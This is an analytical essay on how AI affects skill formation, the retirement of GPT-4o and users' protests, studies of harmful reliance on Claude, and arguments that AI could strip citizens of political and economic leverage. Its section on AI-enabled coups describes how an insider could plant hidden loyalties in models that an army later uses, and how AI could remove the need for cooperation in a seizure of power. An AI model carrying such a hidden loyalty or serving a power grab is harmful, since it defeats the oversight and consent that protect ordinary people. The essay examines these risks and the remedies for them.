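People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with a randomised experiment on 52 programmers, most of them experienced. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

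The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 programmers without AI.

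Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
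| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have chosen to ask questions, so the results don't show that anyone who asks for explanations will learn as much as someone working alone. The 86% figure also comes from only two people. The randomised comparison is much stronger evidence, though it covers about an hour of learning by people who earned a flat fee and had no further use for Trio. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work through a fellowship, sells coding assistants, so the result at least does not favour its sponsor's commercial interests.

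An earlier version of the experiment failed because many participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the first pilot, 35% did, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They may only have wanted to finish sooner, but employees asked to practise without AI will face the same temptation.

In most later studies, the effect depends on how people use the help. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help, and varied the cost of asking. People asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked performed worse once the AI was gone, and their scores with it had overstated what they could do alone. People who put in more effort themselves improved more.

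*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. For most users, practice that suggested AI was replacing their own work was associated with slower growth in skill, though users with links to elite contests showed no such slowdown. Among newcomers who reached a major university contest, those whose practice had shifted further toward this pattern did better without AI. But these newcomers had already passed a selection that removes people who have not learned, so their success does not show that the same habits would help an average student.

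None of this proves that a whole profession is losing its skills, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why we might not know if it were. Employers and AI companies collect plenty of data on how people use the skills they already have, but much less on whether beginners are acquiring them. Counting the clinic's letters, for example, would not show whether its new doctors can write one themselves.

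### GPT-4o's first removal

Users can also build habits around one model. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people came to prefer it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from each consumer account as that account received GPT-5. OpenAI gave no notice period, as the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out, and old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5.

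Users complained in large numbers, many of them during Sam Altman's question session on Reddit. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions. By 8 August Altman had promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, adding that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it." On 12 August GPT-4o returned as a standard choice for all paying users. Altman wrote that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again, according to VentureBeat.

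Only some of the protesters felt they had lost a friend, although press coverage emphasized them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed some emotional attachment. Others were about work. People had spent months learning the model's quirks and building routines around its answers, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business." Paying customers also objected to losing their choice of model. The posts come from people who protested, so they cannot show how common such feelings were among all users.

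### Why the reprieve lasted six months

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI also said that the protests had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities and more settings for tone.

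The 0.1% figure is less decisive than it looks. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people a day. The figure also seems to cover all users, most of whom couldn't select GPT-4o because it was available only to paying users. If one user in twenty could select it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could. That is still a small minority, and OpenAI had a fair case for not maintaining an old model indefinitely for so few people.

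The protesters won six more months, a promise of notice and some influence over the next models. In Hirschman's terms, their voice worked in August because cancellations backed it up and thousands of people had lost the same thing on the same day. By January that coalition had shrunk. Some users had presumably grown used to GPT-5, and OpenAI's improvements in response to the complaints gave others less reason to complain. OpenAI had also kept the power to retire the model. Users knew from Altman's promise to watch usage what the decision would depend on, but they had no right to challenge it.

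The remaining supporters have continued their campaign anyway. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes attempts to recreate the model before it disappeared. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classifies more than 57,000 posts from the movement, about 11% of which concern organising collective action. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that in October 2026 one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the parameters of retired models but keep its training data and methods secret. OpenAI would then not have to pay to run GPT-4o, but it could never recall the model, as with any open-weight model.

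### Notice, preservation and access

How much warning people get depends on what kind of customer they are. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that consumers would get a "heads up," as enterprise customers and users of the API already did, according to *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. (The API is the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.)

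| What OpenAI removed or plans to remove | Date | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT | From 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT again | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| ChatGPT's Standard Voice | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-4o from the API | 14 January 2027 | At least 86 days |

The last date comes from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a website's warning to people whose software may still depend on the model. The Standard Voice dates come from a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), whose organisers say customers rely on the old voices for work, education and accessibility. OpenAI had promised plenty of notice, and it gave 15 days before the February retirement. That may be enough for someone who chats with the model in the evening, but a small business that has to rewrite and test its instructions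 would find it tight. Large organisations get more help, since OpenAI lets them use some older models for a limited transition period (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. The promise ensures that a retired model could return, but does not entitle anyone to use it. Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

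Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which formally retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users can still select it, and others can request it through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declines to promise the same for later models. For a user who has built a routine around one of those, a guaranteed year's notice would be more useful than knowing that a copy is in storage.

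### What the Claude conversations show about reliance

The campaign showed that some people badly wanted to keep GPT-4o, but not whether relying on it was good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful reliance on a different model, Claude. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading individual users' chats.

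The classifiers looked for conversations that could lead a person to believe something false, to adopt moral judgements that were not really her own, or to act against her own values. Having Claude write every message to a partner and sending each one unchanged might count, but asking it to correct a spreadsheet would not. Sharma and colleagues distinguish these effects from loss of skill. On their account, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not control of her life, because she still goes where she wants to go.

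Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Severe dependence, in which a person seems unable to get through the day without the AI, appeared in about 1 in 2,500. But at the rate for distorted beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

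These rates mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether someone took the advice or had asked for similar advice every day for a year. The study is therefore weakest on gradual dependence, which matters most here. A Claude model classified the conversations, although its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

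In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements and regretted it. It stayed high where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

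These ratings make the lesson of GPT-4o's retirement less clear. A provider that keeps whatever its users rate highly may preserve some of the habits that make it hard for them to leave. But overriding their preferences for their own good also means deciding for them, and the provider has a commercial interest in which model they use. Longer notice and some choice of models would at least let users weigh these concerns for themselves.

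### Practising without the system

Critics and defenders of the Polish study both recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend this for trainees, and Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for qualified doctors, in routine work or simulations. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such practice preserves skill, and Levartovsky and Kopylov acknowledge that the training guidelines now in preparation are based on scarce evidence.

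The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practising without AI is enough to preserve skill. Because the tool was off on some days, the doctors did almost half of their later examinations without it, far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. Either the fall in their detection rate had another cause, or this much practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice may also need feedback, for instance from a second examiner or a simulator that shows the doctor what she missed. If the AI does help to find adenomas, a simulator also lets doctors practise without giving real patients a worse examination.

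The experiments suggest that people who are still learning could take an easier precaution by trying the problem first and asking for an explanation instead of an answer. Wu and colleagues' result also suggests that people would use help less if it were slightly less convenient. Neither experiment followed anyone for long enough to show that these habits preserve a skill at work.

An organisation also needs to know whether its fallback works. The clinic could switch the model off for one morning every few months, have the doctors write their letters by hand or with a second model, and count how many patients they see and how many mistakes a colleague finds. If they see half the usual number, the clinic knows roughly how much capacity it would lose in a cut-off and can decide whether to keep a typist or book fewer patients. This test is better evidence than an untested plan, though it does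 not prove that the clinic could manage for a month. It matters most for a sudden loss of access, like that of June 2026, because staff have no notice period in which to relearn anything.

Some skills aren't worth this trouble, such as long division now that we have calculators. The better candidates are skills that people need in order to notice when the AI is wrong, and those that somebody would need within hours if it stopped. For the clinic, that means checking a letter against what the patient said and writing an urgent referral without help.

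AI enabled people to complete unfamiliar tasks, though the programmers were no faster on average and learned less. Some users came to depend on GPT-4o for work or company, but the evidence that professionals lose skills they already had is still weak. Providers hold most of the data on reliance, though Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude's use in a pilot programme. GPT-4o's users could protest and cancel their subscriptions, and in August 2025 that was enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision to withdraw the model. In February 2026, OpenAI had already made its decision, and users had no one outside the company to appeal to.

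## If states and companies need people less: the argument about citizens' leverage

Governments and employers listen to people partly because they need them, and AI could reduce that need. Several researchers fear that whole populations could then have little leverage, like the last users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could retire at little risk once few people still used it.

### The argument in six steps

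The published versions of this argument differ, but they share most of these premises:

1. States and companies need ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They also need enough consent that most people obey the law without force.
2. People can refuse to supply these things, which gives those in power a reason to treat them well.
3. Much of what people now get from the powerful, including wages, schools and political rights, depends on this leverage.
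4. AI, together with robots, could supply most of what states and companies need from people, and do it more cheaply.
5. The powerful would then lose little by ignoring most people's wishes.
6. Elections, courts and customs would not protect people for long if the powerful no longer needed them.

If all six are true, most people would lose their say in how their country is governed and what its economy produces, perhaps permanently. In Emerson's terms, AI would give the stronger party a new alternative, whereas workers who form a union reduce the alternatives their employer has.

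Few people would dispute that employers need workers or that strikes sometimes succeed. The claim that rights grew out of this need is more controversial. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base it on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. For example, a government has a reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to extend the vote if it needs a motivated army.

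The argument depends on a forecast about technology, which gets most of the attention, and on a claim about politics. Even if the forecast is right, the argument fails if laws and elections can protect people whom states and companies no longer need.

### Drift, profit and seizure of power

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow decline in human influence that nobody has to intend. A company that insists on human managers loses business to a rival that lets software decide, so it eventually does the same. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. In this account, the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today because they depend on human effort. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much harm it did.

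Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence the voters and regulators who might restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades by using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of it on lobbying for weaker rules, which let it replace more staff, while the people it dismissed have less money to campaign against it.

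If people lose their wages and the state supports them instead, they come to rely on its payments while it no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's welfare then depends on the state staying responsive to them when it has one less reason to do so.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The relative version is much easier to believe, because the absolute version also requires governments to let their own citizens go without necessities in a very rich economy.

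*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts more weight on what the powerful stand to gain. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Drago and Laine expect most firms to first stop hiring graduates, then lay off junior staff, and later replace managers. In April 2025, they thought AI able to do most valuable work might arrive within a few years, though they expected robots to take longer. Kulveit and colleagues give no such timetable.

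*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines deliberate seizures of power. Someone planning a coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and either group might refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. An insider at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into models that an army later uses. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that are unusually good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The third is easier to imagine because AI companies already use their own models before anyone else does.

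| | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *The Intelligence Curse* | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation becomes unnecessary | Nearly everyone's | Workers' and taxpayers' | That of soldiers, officials and technical staff |
| Speed | Many small steps, with no set timetable | Starts with office jobs within years, then accelerates | The seizure itself could be quick |
| Intent | None needed | Pursuit of profit and power, without a plot | Deliberate |

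A coup would require AI to replace far fewer people, only those whose refusal could stop it. Nurses and plumbers would not have to be replaced. A coup could therefore happen while almost everyone still had a job and paid taxes, so employment figures could not be used to predict it.

None of the three requires an AI system to disobey the people who control it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes concentrated power and mass unemployment as systemic risks for this reason. In a coup, the danger would be an AI system that obeyed every order. A model that refused unlawful orders would provide some of the check that soldiers' consciences provide now, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that armies don't like suppliers to set limits.

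### Do governments that live on oil neglect their citizens?

No country has yet stopped needing its people, so the argument relies on the closest comparison, governments that get much of their money from oil, which takes few workers to extract. Political scientists call these rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income well above the cost of production. If these governments are less answerable to their citizens, governments that live on the profits of AI might be too.

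In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil, gas and coal exports as a share of the economy. He compared these exports with democracy five years later, allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of a group of mostly rich Western countries, and the country's earlier democracy score. He estimated that a country where these exports were worth about 45% of the economy, as in Nigeria or Kuwait, scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

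The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people with no oil exports began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its score would fall by 0.93 points if its initial income was $800 a head, and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Two of Ross's other results bear on the argument about AI. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people than oil does, did not reduce democracy. That is what we would expect if a government's need for workers matters. Ross had also suggested that governments with oil money tax their people less, and that people who pay little tax demand less say in government. But when he added taxes to his calculation, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Other results gave some support to the idea that oil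 money pays for patronage and, more weakly, for repression.

Oil countries also differ from others in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, and Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy without any oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dealt with this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data that go back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected. In a footnote to his own paper, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used this kind of comparison.

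If Ross is right, a government that can raise money without relying on its people becomes somewhat less answerable to them, particularly in a poor country. The argument about AI loses its best historical support if Haber and Menaldo are right instead, but it could still be true, because oil states have always needed soldiers, clerks and police, and AI might replace them too.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no strong effect of oil on democracy before the 1970s but a pronounced one from about 1980. We can learn little from most of the earlier years, because only four countries produced even $100 worth of oil per person in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over their oil industries. After 1980, countries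 without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo could not determine the effect of oil from 53 resource-rich countries without comparing them to countries that lacked resources.

This seems the most convincing reading, but the dispute continues. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of three measures of democracy.

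The comparison between AI and oil depends on who keeps the profits. AI profits now go to private companies, most of them American, rather than to governments. The United States can tax these companies and may come to depend on them for revenue. Portugal is more like an oil country before the 1970s. If American models replaced Portuguese office workers, Portugal would lose income tax without gaining much from the providers' profits. Its government would have less money to spend on its citizens, rather than so much that it could ignore them.

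Andersen and Ross's result is also about autocracies, such as Kuwait, that fail to become democratic. It offers limited evidence for the argument about AI, which mostly concerns established democracies, such as Canada, that might stop being democratic.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the obvious counterexample. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and the country's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, yet Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine, citing the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, attribute this to Norway having been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. They also cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies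 did not.

This is encouraging for rich democracies, which would enter an age of AI with similar institutions. But the Norwegian state has continued to depend on its citizens. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still teach in its schools and staff its army. Norway's example shows that a democracy can manage a huge windfall, but not what happens when a government could also do without its people's work.

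Drago and Laine also compare two oil autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, drawing on work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare.

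Omanis therefore gained a great deal, but not a vote that could remove their ruler. In Pettit's terms, they have a generous master. A future in which revenue from AI pays for everyone's health care could be similar, and it would seem a complete success to anyone who looked only at income statistics.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Employers still need people. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Companies that use AI may also be using it to help their staff rather than replace them.

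Call centres are a better place to look for replacement, because chatbots can do much of the same work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet contact centres and business service firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). That figure covers more than call centre work, and companies may still be moving jobs to the Philippines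 from richer countries.

This is a modest decline in one of the most exposed occupations. Some people have lost income, but employers are still far from being able to ignore workers.

Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of US national income has stayed around 60% for over a century. Some measures have declined gradually since about 2000, well before language models, so a further fall would not by itself suggest that AI was the cause. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so companies still rely heavily on people who can afford to buy things.

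Governments rely on people too. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest came from taxes on people's earnings and spending. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether this mix of revenue begins to resemble that of Norway, where about 30% comes from oil, or Saudi Arabia, where 75% does. A rising corporate share would be a useful but rough warning sign, because corporate taxes also rise when companies that rely on human workers have a good year.

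None of these figures can rule out a sudden change later. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled a scenario in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. In another, machines never become able to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Good wages today would be consistent with either scenario. The figures also measure only whether people have jobs and money, which is just part of the reason others have to listen to them.

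### Votes, customers and better tools

Critics can object that the power of votes and laws does not depend on economic need alone. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Children and people with severe disabilities have legal rights that do not depend on what they produce. Officials usually obey a court regardless of how much tax the winner pays.

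Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions matter, but they think incentives matter more in the long run. One of their examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron made it possible to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Examples like this show that technology can change who has power, but it is easy to pick cases that fit, and we can't infer from ancient warfare how quickly a modern constitution would fail.

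Pensioners are also an imperfect counterexample, because workers who expect to retire have a reason to defend pensions. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose that support. They would still have votes, though, so the argument needs to explain why those votes would stop mattering. Of the three versions, *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the clearest answer, that someone with an obedient army could refuse to leave office. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but decide less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. This is possible, but it is a prediction about how politicians would behave, and oil revenue offers little evidence for it.

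Another objection is that owners need customers, and would have few if nobody earned a wage. But this gives any one company little reason to keep its staff. Suppose a company pays its staff £30 million a year and makes a thousandth of all the sales in its country. If it dismisses everyone, and they had been spending all their wages, it loses about £30,000 in sales and saves £30 million, minus the cost of the AI. If every company does the same, they all lose their customers, but none can prevent that by keeping its own staff.

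Drago and Laine add that production does not have to depend on ordinary shoppers, because companies could sell energy, land and computing power to one another, to governments and to the very rich. This trade could eventually support a large economy, but supermarkets and phone makers would lose most of their business during the transition. Their owners would therefore have a strong reason to support payments that let people keep buying things. Companies' need for customers may protect people's incomes better than it protects their political influence, because shareholders can profit from people's spending whether or not those people can vote.

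Rulers also need some legitimacy, because even with good surveillance they would find it hard to govern millions of people who hated them. Drago and Laine reply that AI could help a government detect opposition early and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. These fears are reasonable, but the AI would have to work reliably against people trying to deceive or sabotage it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption that the gradual scenarios share, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A depression, a war over chips or a government elected by angry unemployed voters could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push countries to continue anyway. That is plausible for the United States and China, but the slower the decline is, the more elections there will be that could interrupt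 it.

AI may also make citizens stronger. A patient recovering from a broken hip could have a model read her insurer's refusal, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal in minutes. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faster than people could alone. Such help would matter most where people now lose because they lack time or expertise, as with the 88% of Medicare Advantage denials that go unappealed. It would matter much less against an official who can ignore a well-argued appeal. The insurer will also have AI, and the patient's model may belong to a company that does business with the insurer.

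People clearly have leverage because states and companies need them, and losing it would be dangerous, but they would not necessarily lose their other protections too. The claim that laws and elections would fail without this leverage is the weakest of the six, at least for countries that are already rich and democratic. It is more believable where courts and elections are already weak.

### Which remedies would keep people's leverage?

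Some proposals replace lost income, while others keep the powerful in need of people or give citizens a way to stop them.

| Remedy | Which of the four questions it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of part of the AI industry | Whose income depends on what, and who can inspect, if the shares carry rights to information | Whoever controls the payments gains power |
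| Taxes on capital or AI revenue | Whose income depends on what | The state comes to depend on AI companies |
| Legal limits on automated enforcement | Who can refuse, appeal or override | Officials may approve whatever the software suggests |
| Checks for hidden loyalties in models | Who can inspect | Somebody has to act on the findings |
| AI systems that individuals control | Who gains capacity, and who can refuse or switch | Dangerous abilities spread too |

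A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would work much like Norway's oil fund. It would give people an income if their jobs disappeared, but the terms of the payments matter as much as their size. If a minister could cut off anyone's payments, the fund would make people more dependent on the government. The minister would have much less discretion if the law guaranteed the payments equally to everyone and courts enforced it.

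Shares can also lose their importance. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A fund that bought into today's AI companies might own little of the companies that matter in twenty years, unless it kept investing in new ones.

Taxes on capital are more familiar, and governments can start with those they already have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income might fall behind its rivals. Countries could reduce that risk by agreeing on a minimum rate. But taxes alone leave AI companies in a strong position, since a government that gets half its revenue from three companies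 will hesitate to fine them.

Limits on automated enforcement address power more directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions in general. A law based on this idea could require a named official to approve each arrest, eviction, benefit cut or lethal attack, and protect officials who refuse. A government that wanted to arrest ten thousand protesters would still need many people to agree.

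This safeguard has drawbacks. Human officials are slow and sometimes cruel or corrupt, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Human review can also be a formality, as the Amsterdam judges found with Uber's reviewers in Kraków. Routine uses such as speed cameras don't need a constitutional safeguard. The strictest rules should cover decisions that take away someone's liberty, home or life, where the delay seems worth accepting.

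Davidson and colleagues want developers to guard against a coup by training models to refuse to help, letting outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful systems with several institutions that can restrain one another. These measures are useful even if mass unemployment never comes. Drago and Laine would go further and spread AI widely, in forms that make people better at their work and that individual users control. They also want stronger defences against hacking and disease, because making it impossible to take AI away from citizens would also protect criminals' access to it.

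Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for the whole problem. They expect rules that limit AI to be mostly temporary, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. So timing may matter more than the choice of remedy. Norway, for example, had its courts, press and elections in place before it found oil. People who still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes are in a much better position to demand such laws than they would be if states and companies came to need them less.
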